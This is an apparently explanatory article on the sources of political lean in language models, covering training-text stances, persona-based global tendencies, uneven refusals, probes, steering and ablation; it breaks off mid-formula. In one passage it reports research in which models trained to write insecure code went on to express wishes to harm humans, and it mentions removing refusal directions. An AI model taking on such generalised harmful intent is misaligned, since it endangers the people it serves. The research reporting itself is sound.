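# Topic-level and global explanations of a language model's political stance

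## What are the three explanations, and what does each predict?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many of their users ask about politics. The answers often take a side, and in most models that researchers have tested, they lean left. The cause is disputed, but a developer who wants to reduce the slant needs to know it to decide whether to change the training text, the assistant's character, or the rules on what it will decline to discuss.

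Someone might ask a model, in a dozen different wordings, whether the legal minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour, and find that nearly every answer is in favour. One possible explanation is that the model learned from many documents about the minimum wage, most of them in favour of raising it, and its answers follow that balance. If most of those documents had opposed raising it, the model's answers would have too, but its answers on gun control would be the same as they are now. A second possible explanation is that training produced an assistant that writes roughly as a left-of-centre professional would, and it favours a higher minimum wage because such people tend to. A third is that training taught the model to decline requests to argue against the minimum wage more readily than requests to argue for it. The answers it does give would then lean left even if nothing else in the model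 did.

Here, a *stance* is the side a model consistently takes on a stated political question, however the question is worded. Consistency is hard to establish with only a few prompts. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) gave their models 239 policy statements, each in 72 versions, and repeated each version 30 times. They scored the answers from −1 to 1, where a score near zero means that the model switches between agreeing and disagreeing. A *lean* is the overall left or right tendency of a set of stances.

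### How a model learns to answer, and to decline

Language models are trained in stages. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents. It stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. The result is called a base model, and it continues text rather than answering questions. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) gives the example of a base model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and continues with a question about the capital of Germany.

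Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on pairs of prompts and good responses. A few thousand pairs can be enough for the model to also answer questions that weren't in the training data. Developers then train it on human preferences. The model writes several answers to each prompt (between four and nine in the procedure Timoneda describes), and annotators rank them. Developers train a second model to predict these rankings, then adjust the assistant until the second model scores its answers highly.

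Refusal training is also part of post-training. Developers include requests for which the preferred response is to decline or to present both sides without choosing one. For other requests, annotators rank the responses using written rules and their own judgement. Companies may also add filters to the finished product that block a request before it reaches the model. Timoneda notes that an outside observer usually cannot tell which of these steps produced the behaviour.

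### The explanations stated

According to the **topic-level explanation**, a model's stance on each topic comes from the pre-training or post-training text on that topic. In its strict form, this explanation predicts that text on one topic doesn't affect stances on others, so text about wages shapes the stance on wages but not the stance on guns. The model can still have a general lean, because if the text skews left on most topics, most of its stances will too.

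The **global explanation** is that one general political tendency or character produces a model's stances on all topics. Its best-developed basis is an account of AI assistants in general, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model learns to simulate a huge number of characters during pre-training, because predicting a speech or a forum quarrel requires some model of the people in it. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines such a persona as the set of traits, values and style that persist across documents from one speaker. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still be one persona, provided their values stay the same.

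If this is right, a training example teaches the model a response and also gives it evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. In Marks and colleagues' main example, models trained to write insecure code went on to express wishes to harm humans, presumably because a person who plants security holes is more likely to be malicious. The political analogue would be a model that learns to defend the minimum wage and becomes more favourable to gun control. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. A global tendency could also arise without a persona, for instance if annotators preferred progressive phrasing on every subject.

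The **refusal explanation** is that training a model to decline certain requests creates, distorts or hides its political slant. Uneven refusal is easy to find, though the difference is sometimes small. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) reported that 18 models declined 2.1% of neutral questions about Joe Biden's policies and 3.9% of those about Donald Trump's.

All three explanations can be partly true of the same model, and even of the same stance. Finding the training stage at which a slant appears does not decide between them. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared base and post-trained versions of seven models by asking which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. The base version of Qwen 2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, was close to neutral on China (−0.15 in log-odds, where zero means even odds). The post-trained version scored +2.91,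 or odds of roughly 18 to 1 in China's favour. This is good evidence that something in post-training mattered, but the cause could have been example answers about China, a general national loyalty in the assistant's character, or a learned reluctance to fault one country. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that base models may have preferences that a forced-choice question does not reveal.

### Looking inside

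Some of the evidence comes from the model's internal state. While a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called the *activation*. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small Meta model that researchers often study because anyone can download it, has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 entries. Each list can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a *direction* is a line in that space along which some property, such as party, varies. Researchers usually find a direction by comparing the activations from contrasting texts. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, describes finding a separate direction for each political dimension by feeding a model opposed left and right statements and taking the difference between the resulting activations.

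A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes on Llama's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, with the author's party as the label. *Steering* means adding a direction to the activations while the model writes, and *ablation* means removing a direction or component to see what changes. Tam did both while the model completed "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would". When steered left, the model cited a study by the Economic Policy Institute and predicted higher earnings for about 41 million workers. When steered right, it cited the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and a cost of about $1,200 a year to the average family. With the party direction ablated, it predicted that low-income workers would benefit, but also that labour costs would rise and jobs might be lost.

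A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that represents an activation with a few features out of many, in the hope that people can interpret each feature individually. Tam's had 32,768 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once. Some were active almost only on one party's talking points.

### Representing a view and holding it

A model that predicts text well has to track whether a Republican or a Democrat is speaking, since they go on to say different things. A party direction should therefore appear in any competent model, including one with no political lean, so Tam's experiment does not show that this direction encodes the model's own political stance. A model *represents* a view when its internal state carries information about who says what, and it *holds* a view, in the thin sense relevant here, when it takes that side by default, with no instruction to play a part.

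The clearest evidence that a model can carry both a liberal and a conservative outlook, and use either, comes from *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026). The paper placed 9,493 common English words on two axes inside Llama 3.1 8B, one from liberal to conservative and one from good to bad, and tested whether words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good". With no instruction, there was essentially no correlation (.02). With the instruction "Respond as an American liberal Democrat", the correlation between "liberal" and "good" rose to .75. With the matching conservative instruction, the relation reversed, and "conservative" correlated with "good" at .79.

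Yet the same model, with no instruction, tends to endorse liberal positions. Kozlowski and colleagues also trained a probe to separate true from false statements on uncontroversial matters, then applied it to disputed claims that liberals usually accept. With no persona, the probe gave these claims a median 86% probability of being true. The figure was 98% under the liberal persona and well below 50% under the conservative one. The default lean therefore appears in particular claims without any general warmth towards the word "liberal". This is consistent with the topic-level explanation, though a global tendency could take some form other than attachment to a label. However, the disputed claims covered subjects such as climate change and election fraud, where a model may endorse the liberal position because the evidence supports it.

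The distinction also affects how to read behavioural tests. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with American legislators by prompting each model to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives and vote on 1,221 bills and resolutions. The votes show the political position of the legislator the model plays, which may differ from the position the model takes without an assigned role.

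### A simple model

The explanations fit into one line of arithmetic. Let the stance on topic *t* be

*s*(*t*) = *g* + *d*(*t*),

where *g* is a global lean that every topic shares and *d*(*t*) is whatever the topic adds or subtracts. Let 1 stand for firmly left and −1 for firmly right. An observer sees *s*(*t*) only when the model does not refuse. Here is an invented case with a global lean of 0.3:

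| Topic | *g* | *d*(*t*) | Stance *s*(*t*) | Share refused | Score if a refusal counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 50% | 0.30 |
| Gun control | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 90% | 0.04 |
| Police funding | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0% | −0.10 |
| Average | | | 0.3 | | 0.08 |

The stances alone don't determine *g*, because a model with no global lean and topic terms of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.1 would give exactly the same answers. To tell the two models apart, someone has to change something and see which stances move. Suppose a developer fine-tunes both models (trains them further on a small, chosen dataset) with right-leaning answers about wages until the wage stance reaches zero. In the model with no global lean, gun control stays at 0.4 and police funding at −0.1. In the model from the table, if half of the change runs through *g*, the global lean drops to zero and the other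 two stances fall to 0.1 and −0.4, although neither topic appeared in the new data.

Scoring refusals as neutral also distorts the average. An auditor who did this would find an average of 0.08 and call this model balanced, although its stances average 0.3. Timoneda makes the same point with a 0-to-10 scale on abortion, where a system that refuses everyone, one that always gives a balanced answer, and one that tells liberals and conservatives what each wants to hear can all average 5.

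Refusal can also create a slant in answers that would otherwise balance out. Suppose a model would write 100 answers on a topic, 50 left-leaning ones scoring 0.5 and 50 right-leaning ones scoring −0.5, for an average of zero. If it declines to give 10 of the left-leaning answers and 40 of the right-leaning ones, the remaining 50 answers average 0.3.

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, made this separation statistically. They first estimated how likely a model was to avoid taking a position on each of 105 political statements, then estimated the direction of the answers it did give. ChatGPT 3.5 avoided taking a position 92.55% of the time and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, 55.02%. Wachter and colleagues concluded that such models are less partisan than earlier studies had claimed. That seems to be an accurate description of what users of those now-old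 models saw. It is weaker evidence about the models' underlying stances, since the estimate for ChatGPT depends on the roughly 7% of responses that took a side.

### Five tests

| Test | Topic-level explanation | Global explanation | Refusal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare stances across topics | Side and strength vary with the text on each topic | Most stances fall on one side, and models that lean further on one topic lean further on others | The pattern changes when the question format makes refusal harder |
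| Change the training text on one topic | That stance moves and the rest stay | That stance moves little, unless the new text alters the general tendency, and then all move | Stances change only where the text alters what the model declines |
| Fine-tune on one topic, measure the others | The others stay | The others move the same way | The others appear to move because the model stops refusing |
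| Remove one internal direction | Only topics tied to that direction change | Stances on all topics move towards the centre | Removing a refusal direction brings out answers that were missing |
| Count refusals apart from answers | The slant remains, topic by topic | The slant remains across topics | Refusal rates differ by side or topic, and account for much of the slant |

The predictions are for pure versions of each explanation, and real results will usually be mixed. Tests that use fine-tuning can also mislead, because the training may change a model in ways unrelated to politics. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) trained models on economics answers and tested them on other subjects. To check for unrelated changes, it included control questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Fine-tuning may also remove refusals.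 When Wachter and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT 3.5, avoidance fell from 92.55% to 0.42% with liberal material and to 1.66% with conservative material. If a model's stance seems to have shifted after such training, the model may have held that stance before but avoided expressing it.

Refusal counts depend on how a study defines refusal. Timoneda includes any answer that takes no position, while many audits record only explicit refusals. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of questions about international conflicts, separates full refusals from partial ones and also reports how often a model refuses only one side of a matched pair. The rate of these one-sided refusals was 18.0% for Qwen3.5-122B and zero for Gemma-4-31B.

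Ablation is the hardest test to interpret when it fails. Some of Tam's completions kept a detectable lean after she removed the party direction, and she offers three possible reasons, more than one of which could be true. The lean may be spread through the weights rather than represented along that one direction. Partisanship may occupy several dimensions, of which the probe found the strongest. Or later layers may rebuild what the ablation removed. Only the first reason favours a particular view of where the lean is stored, and even a lean spread through the weights could be general or specific to each topic. Removing refusal presents a similar difficulty. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, with a shared core, so removing one direction can leave others working.

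## Does a model lean the same way on every topic?

Audits of language models often report a single result, such as a point left of centre on a chart, which may not describe the model's stances on particular topics. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) checked this with 239 statements from seven European countries' voting-advice questionnaires, online tools that match voters to parties. They called a reliable preference on individual policies a political bias, and reserved "worldview" for preferences that also fit together across policies.

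They counted a model's answer to a statement only if it was reliable. Among other things, the model had to give the opposite answer when they negated or reversed the statement, so a model that agreed with everything would have failed.

The medium-sized and large models supported a bigger welfare state, a liberal society and, to varying degrees, environmental protection. But the largest two, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, also favoured law and order, usually a right-wing position, and models generally took no clear side on restricting migration. Ceron and colleagues concluded that the models had political biases but no consistent worldview. Those models are several generations old, but the leanings of newer ones also vary by topic.

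### Scores on eight issues

The most detailed results by topic come from *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, whose revised version covers 43 models, including some that were current in spring 2026. The researchers told each model to pretend to be an American voter and to support or oppose each of 46 policies from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 voters. They scored the answers on each issue on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican, so a negative score is to the left of the average strong Democrat.

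| Issue | Median voter | GPT-4o | GPT 5.4 | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Grok 4 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Guns | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.33 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.46 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | −0.34 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.34 | 0.03 | −0.34 |
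| Climate | 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.02 | 0.37 | −0.02 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| Policing | 0.43 | −0.52 | 0.44 | 0.44 | −0.18 | 1.11 | 0.84 |
| Spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

GPT-4o leans almost uniformly, scoring at or to the left of strong Democrats on all eight issues. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scores the same as GPT-4o on health care and spending but is to the right of the average strong Republican on guns. Grok 4 matches Claude on guns and GPT-4o on abortion. DeepSeek is most conservative on policing. So models with similar overall positions can differ widely on a given topic.

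The paper's main claim is that moderate averages conceal strongly partisan positions that offset one another, as they do in many moderate voters. The scores support this for some models, but across all models and issues, about half of the positions are to the left of the average strong Democrat and only about 3% are to the right of the average strong Republican. The models lean furthest left on health care, government spending, climate and welfare. On guns, immigration and taxes, most models fall between the two parties. Models hardly differ on health care, where 32 of the 39 with published scores have the same score, −0.21.

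### What an average leaves out

Here are four invented models, scored as in the previous section, with 1 for firmly left and −1 for firmly right:

| Model | Health care | Climate | Guns | Policing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

A and B have the same average, but only A leans the same way on every topic. C and D also have the same average as each other, but C is 0.2 to the right of B on every topic, while D differs from B only on health care.

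A one-factor analysis looks for such a dial. It takes the stances of many models (or people) and fits

*s*ᵢ(*t*) = *m*(*t*) + *w*(*t*)*f*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ(*t*),

where *m*(*t*) is the average stance on topic *t*, *f*ᵢ is respondent *i*'s position on a common scale, *w*(*t*) is how closely the topic follows that scale, and *e*ᵢ(*t*) is what remains. If the remainders are small, one number per respondent predicts most of the differences between them. B and C fit this pattern, while B and D do not.

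*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* used principal components analysis, a close relative of this method, and found that one dimension explained 32% of the variation in answers to the 46 questions. The data contained 60,000 American voters and 41 models, so this figure mostly reflects how much of the variation among voters a left–right scale captures. Models may not vary along the same scale.

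If the global explanation is right, models further to the left on one topic should also be further to the left on others. The published 2022 scores for 39 models allow a rough check. Across these models, the correlation between immigration and abortion scores is 0.57, which is what a common factor would produce. But the correlation is only 0.11 between guns and policing and −0.27 between abortion and policing, so a single factor doesn't seem to account for the differences between these models.

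This evidence against a global lean may be weaker than it looks. Factor analysis detects only what varies between respondents, so if every developer's training pushed every model equally far left, that shift would be part of *m*(*t*) and the analysis would miss it. Each topic score also rests on few questions, which tends to shrink correlations. The survey has only four questions on immigration, and most models' scores on that topic are close to 0, 0.5 or 0.94, so changing a single answer can probably move a model by half the distance between the parties.

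With so few questions, even a model with a uniform lean would often look uneven. Suppose a model has an 82% chance of giving the liberal answer to every question, whatever the topic. On a topic with four questions, it will give at least two conservative answers about 15% of the time. Over eight such topics, it has a 73% chance of looking balanced or conservative on at least one.

The paper's measure of inconsistency can't settle this either. It codes each conservative answer as 1 and each liberal answer as −1, then takes the variance. Models average 0.60, about the same as strong partisans (0.61) and below the median voter (0.79). The variance of such answers is 1 minus the square of their mean, so it depends only on the overall balance of conservative and liberal answers. A variance of 0.60 means that about 18% of a left-leaning model's answers are conservative, whether those answers are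 all about guns or spread across every topic.

Results that recur with different questions are more trustworthy. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.70 on six abortion questions from the 2022 survey and −0.21 on six from the 2024 survey, so its apparent conservatism on abortion may depend on which questions were asked. It scored 1.05 on guns in 2022 and 0.99 on a 2024 scale that combined guns and policing.

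### Legislators, judges and referendums

The same models appear to lean differently when researchers give them different roles. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* asked them to act as voters, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices. As voters, all the models were on the Democratic side, and even the most conservative were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. For Congress, the researchers used W-NOMINATE, a standard method that places legislators close together if they tend to vote alike. The models were spread across almost the whole gap between the parties on its main partisan dimension, but most were on the liberal side of a second dimension, usually read as civil rights and social justice. In 1,749 Supreme Court cases, every model was to the left of Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kennedy, both moderate conservatives. Most models still agreed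 about equally often with justices appointed by each party, because many cases end in near-unanimous rulings.

The models' ranking also changes. GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was among the most conservative as a legislator and among the most liberal as a voter, while Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE showed the opposite pattern. A single strong political tendency shouldn't produce such reversals. However, a short description of a bill often gives little indication of which party supported it, so some of these votes may not express a political stance.

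In Switzerland, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) also found that models' political lean depended on the questions. Barmettler gave 66 models Smartvote, a voting-advice questionnaire that 184 elected members of the Swiss parliament had also completed. The models were significantly left of centre in 9 of 13 policy categories. The exceptions were security, foreign policy, ethics, and democracy and media. Security and foreign policy overlap with the areas where Ceron and colleagues had found older models to be conservative or undecided.

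He then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026, and asked them to vote yes or no. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main version of the test, which left eight models. To compare the two tests, Barmettler ordered six parties from left to right and correlated that order with each model's agreement with them. The average correlation was −0.77 on the questionnaire, meaning that the models tended to agree less with parties further to the right. On the referendums it was +0.34, and no individual model's correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero. Most models now agreed most with parties near the centre. On the questionnaire they had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with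 the Social Democrats. A model's position on the first test didn't predict its position on the second, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious about concrete proposals. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects change will look less left-wing. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large fit this explanation well. Grok voted yes only 3 times out of 48, rejecting 91% of progressive proposals and 94% of conservative ones, and Mistral voted yes 8 times. The other six models didn't deviate significantly from an even split between yes and no, so a general dislike of change can't be the whole explanation for them.

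The contrast between principle and practice is also less clear than the paper's title suggests. One Smartvote question is about a concrete proposal, a Swiss national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler also did not match the two tests by topic. If a model's lean varies by topic, a different mix of topics can shift its average even if none of its stances change.

Memory of the results is another possible cause. GPT-5.4 voted with the actual outcome in 47 of the 48 referendums, and it may have seen many of them in training. If the centrist parties were usually on the winning side, remembering the results would make a model agree with them more often, though Barmettler argues that memory wouldn't affect which party a model agrees with. He found no significant drop in accuracy for referendums held after a model's release, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the two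 models he describes in detail had only eight such votes each.

The language of the question also mattered. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the referendums. Mistral did so on only half, so its answer in German alone is weak evidence of a stance.

### Are the answers stable enough to compare?

All the findings so far depend on asking models to choose from fixed answers. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a poor way to measure their opinions. The paper studies the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions that a respondent must agree or disagree with and offers no neutral option. Of 12 earlier papers that had used the test on language models, 10 had instructed the models to pick an answer. When Röttger and colleagues left out that instruction, all ten of the models they tested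 often failed to choose, and four never chose an answer. Most of these responses contained a statement that an AI has no personal opinions, and many gave arguments for both sides.

Small changes in wording also mattered. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, rather than say how it "perceives" a proposition, more than doubled its distance from the centre on both of the test's axes. Across ten such rewordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions. When the researchers asked for free text, such as a blog post with a clear stance, GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 propositions that it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice version, and none changed the other way. This one-sided shift suggests that some of the original answers came from a habit of agreeing. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models on tasks like those of real users and limiting any conclusion to the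 setting tested.

The objection is more damaging to topic scores than to an overall lean. Both models that Röttger and colleagues examined closely stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart throughout the rewordings. Errors on individual questions partly cancel out over 62 propositions, but over four or six they can easily reverse a topic's score. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test by citing a 2024 study by Rozado, in which the direction of models' lean was consistent across different questionnaires. That consistency is good evidence on whether models lean left overall, but it doesn't show whether their stances on guns or immigration are stable.

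Newer models seem steadier. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* repeated its voter questions with different instructions and measured agreement with the original answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across the 33 models that still answered most questions, agreement averaged 0.77 when the wording changed, 0.72 without the instruction to pretend, and 0.62 when the model was told to answer as a language model. On the rewordings, GPT-4o scored 0.96 and the smaller Falcon 3 scored 0.52. Models that mostly stopped answering belong under the refusal explanation.

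The same paper also tested free-text responses by giving five newer models 1,019 political prompts that American users had sent to ChatGPT. Three other language models labeled each response as liberal, conservative or neutral. Most responses were neutral. Among the rest, every model gave more liberal responses than conservative ones, with gaps ranging from 7 percentage points (Grok 4.1 Fast) to 24 (Mistral Large 3). All five leaned liberal on criminal justice reform, racial equality, economic inequality and the environment, but Grok leaned conservative on surveillance and on war and the military.

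This is good evidence that the left lean isn't just a product of multiple-choice questions. It is less useful for mapping stances topic by topic. The paper notes that the conversations match its survey results in overall direction but not issue by issue. The three judges agreed only modestly, and they may have had leans of their own. Roughly a third of Grok's "conservative" responses were to prompts about alternate histories involving the Nazis, so they are weak evidence of its stance on any current policy.

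Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) also avoided direct questions in *Through the LLM Looking Glass*. They had seven small models write a Democratic and a Republican article on each of 1,000 political topics, then asked each model which of its own two articles it preferred, without saying where they came from. All seven chose the Democratic article more often. The results were more mixed for socialist and capitalist articles on economic headlines. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 chose the Democratic article 59% of the time and the socialist one 67%. Mistral's model also chose the Democratic article 59% of the time, but was almost evenly split on economics. A model might prefer an article because it is better written, but that wouldn't obviously explain why two models with the same party preference differ on economics.

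### What could cause the variation

These results are hard to reconcile with a purely uniform lean. Individual topic scores are noisy, but studies that used different models, countries and questions found exceptions on crime, policing, guns or security. The variation doesn't show where the stances came from. Training text may be more mixed on policing than on health care, which would fit the topic-level explanation. Post-training may also have pushed some topics further than others, or models may decline to answer on one side of some topics.

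A model that writes as a single character could also lean differently on different topics. Most people who vote for a left-wing party disagree with it about something, and a model writing as such a person might reproduce those disagreements along with the general outlook. The global explanation is therefore consistent with a lot of variation between topics, as long as the mix of views resembles one found in real people.

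There is also some evidence of a general influence in addition to the variation between topics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compared base and post-trained versions of three models on the voter survey. After post-training, the share of conservative answers fell from 37% to 20% in Falcon 3, from 26% to 17% in Llama 3.1 70B, and from 46% to 20% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Base models are poor at answering survey questions, and a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, chose whichever option came first, so some of the balance in the base models' answers may have been noise. Even a real shift would not show whether post-training made one general change or many separate ones.

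## Do a model's stances match the text it was trained on?

If models learn their stances topic by topic, a model should lean furthest left on the topics where its training text does. Researchers need the training text to check this, and most developers keep theirs secret. They therefore rely on a few open models, mainly the OLMo family from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the data for each stage of training.

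In the most thorough comparison, Ceron and colleagues measured the political content of six training datasets and the stances of the models trained on them. They revised the study in 2026 to cover OLMo 3. Four of the datasets were used to train OLMo 3: the main pre-training corpus (Dolma 3), a more heavily filtered corpus for the end of pre-training (Dolmino 3), a set of example answers, and a set of preference comparisons. The other two, RefinedWeb and the Pile, are the pre-training corpora of the older models Falcon 2 and Pythia, respectively.

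### How far left is the text?

These corpora are too big to classify in full. The version of Dolma used to train OLMo 2, for example, is 22.4 terabytes. Ceron and colleagues therefore drew random samples, mostly of about 200,000 documents, and left out collections of computer code. When they sampled OLMo 2's Dolma at two sizes, 4.1% of documents in the smaller sample and 4.3% in the larger one leaned left, so sampling error is probably small.

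Classification error is a bigger concern. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled documents as left, right or neutral. On 2,923 American news articles that people had labelled, Qwen was right 71% of the time and Gemma 70%. But Qwen correctly labelled 73% of the right-leaning articles and only 51% of the left-leaning ones. It labelled most of the left-leaning articles it missed as neutral. Gemma made similar errors on left-leaning articles. If the classifiers make the same mistakes on web pages, the study undercounts left-leaning text.

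Even so, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets. The ratio ranged from 1.66 to 2.55 to 1 in the pre-training data, and was 6.28 and 4.46 to 1 in the two post-training datasets. An earlier version of the study, which used an older classifier and OLMo 2's data, found pre-training ratios between 2.3 and 3.1 and post-training ratios of about 12 and 6. The direction of the imbalance therefore seems secure, but its size depends on the classifier. Most documents take no side. In the earlier version, only 4% to 7% of the pre-training documents and about 2% of the post-training ones leaned either way.

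Ceron and colleagues also counted documents from 94 American news outlets of known political lean. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.34% of RefinedWeb and right-leaning ones 0.22%, a ratio of about 6 to 1. Much of that gap arises because the list has 74 outlets on the left and 20 on the right. Per outlet, the ratio is about 1.6 to 1, close to the bottom of the range from the classifiers.

### From documents to stances

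An overall ratio can't separate the explanations, since left-leaning text could produce either a general lean or a collection of separate stances. So Ceron and colleagues also measured the text on eight broad policies. For each policy, a classifier decided whether a document supported it, opposed it or did neither. The stance of a dataset on that policy is

(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*),

where *S* is the number of supporting documents and *O* the number of opposing ones. With 300 in support and 100 against, the stance is 0.5. Neutral documents drop out.

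On 200 documents labelled by hand by two people, the Qwen3.6-27B classifier averaged 77% precision (the share of its labels that were correct) and 88% recall (the share of true cases it found). It did worst on law and order, with 69% precision and 83% recall. Errors of this size can change a result. An earlier version of the study, which used a weaker classifier, found that the pre-training text opposed an open foreign policy on balance, but the revised counts for RefinedWeb and the Pile show that the text favoured one.

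The models' stances come from the 239 policy statements described in the first section, most of which count for or against one or more of the eight policies. The score for a policy gives more weight to statements that the model answers consistently. If a model scores 0.9 on one statement and −0.1 on another, the plain average is 0.4 but the weighted score is 0.8. This stops random answers from diluting a stance, but it can also make mixed answers look like a firm stance.

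The table gives the stances of two of the corpora, calculated from the published counts. "Liberal economic policy" here means free markets and deregulation, and "restrictive financial policy" means spending cuts and debt reduction.

| Policy | Left-wing side | RefinedWeb: documents taking a side | RefinedWeb: stance | Pile: documents taking a side | Pile: stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded welfare state | Support | 968 | 0.36 | 1,418 | 0.37 |
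| Open foreign policy | Support | 782 | 0.21 | 1,351 | 0.17 |
| Environmental protection | Support | 1,056 | 0.59 | 1,374 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society | Support | 2,685 | 0.52 | 3,584 | 0.51 |
| Law and order | Oppose | 1,624 | −0.13 | 2,708 | −0.16 |
| Liberal economic policy | Oppose | 1,550 | −0.49 | 2,291 | −0.47 |
| Restrictive financial policy | Oppose | 976 | −0.41 | 1,424 | −0.47 |
| Restrictive migration policy | Oppose | 514 | −0.09 | 992 | −0.07 |

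The text leans left on all eight policies, but much further on the environment than on migration. Ceron and colleagues correlated the stances of each dataset with those of the model trained on it. The correlations were between 0.88 and 0.96 for Falcon 2 and for OLMo 3 at each stage, but the correlation for Pythia was 0.66, which is not statistically significant. They conclude that models closely mirror the political balance of their training text, but note that correlation does not establish causation.

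However, with only eight policies, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.88 runs from about 0.46 to 0.98, so Falcon's result is statistically compatible with Pythia's. The categories are also broad. In foreign policy, for example, most of the statements concern the European Union, while the documents are mainly about matters such as Ukraine, the Middle East and American trade.

### What a uniform lean would score

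The inference has a more basic problem, which Ceron and colleagues don't discuss. The calculations below are not in their paper. Support is the left-wing position on four of the policies and the right-wing position on the other four. A model that leans left by the same amount on every policy will therefore score positive on the first four and negative on the rest. Left-leaning text will show the same pattern, so its scores will correlate strongly with the model's even if the model has learned nothing specific to any topic.

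Here is an invented example, with the policies in the same order as above:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, as worded | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Model, as worded | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Text, left as positive | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Model, left as positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

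In the first two rows, the text averages 0.15 and the model averages zero. The products of their deviations from these averages add up to 2.0, and the squared deviations add up to 2.42 for the text and 2.0 for the model. The correlation is

*r* = 2.0 / √(2.42 × 2.0) = 2.0 / 2.2 = 0.91.

This apparent close match between text and model disappears if we reverse the scores for the last four policies so that a positive score always means left. The model then has the same stance on every policy, so there is no variation for the text to explain and the correlation is undefined.

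The result is much the same with the real counts. A perfectly uniform left lean would correlate with the stances in RefinedWeb at 0.91, slightly above Falcon's actual 0.88, and with those in the Pile at 0.90, well above Pythia's 0.66. Its correlation with the preference data for OLMo 2 would be 0.97, higher than any correlation the study reports for OLMo 3.

This evidence doesn't show that the models have a uniform lean. A model that followed its training text exactly on every topic would also have a high correlation, so correlations between 0.88 and 0.96 are expected under either explanation.

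A re-analysis could separate them using the same data. It would code every policy so that left is positive, then fit the line

*s*(*t*) = *g* + *b* *x*(*t*),

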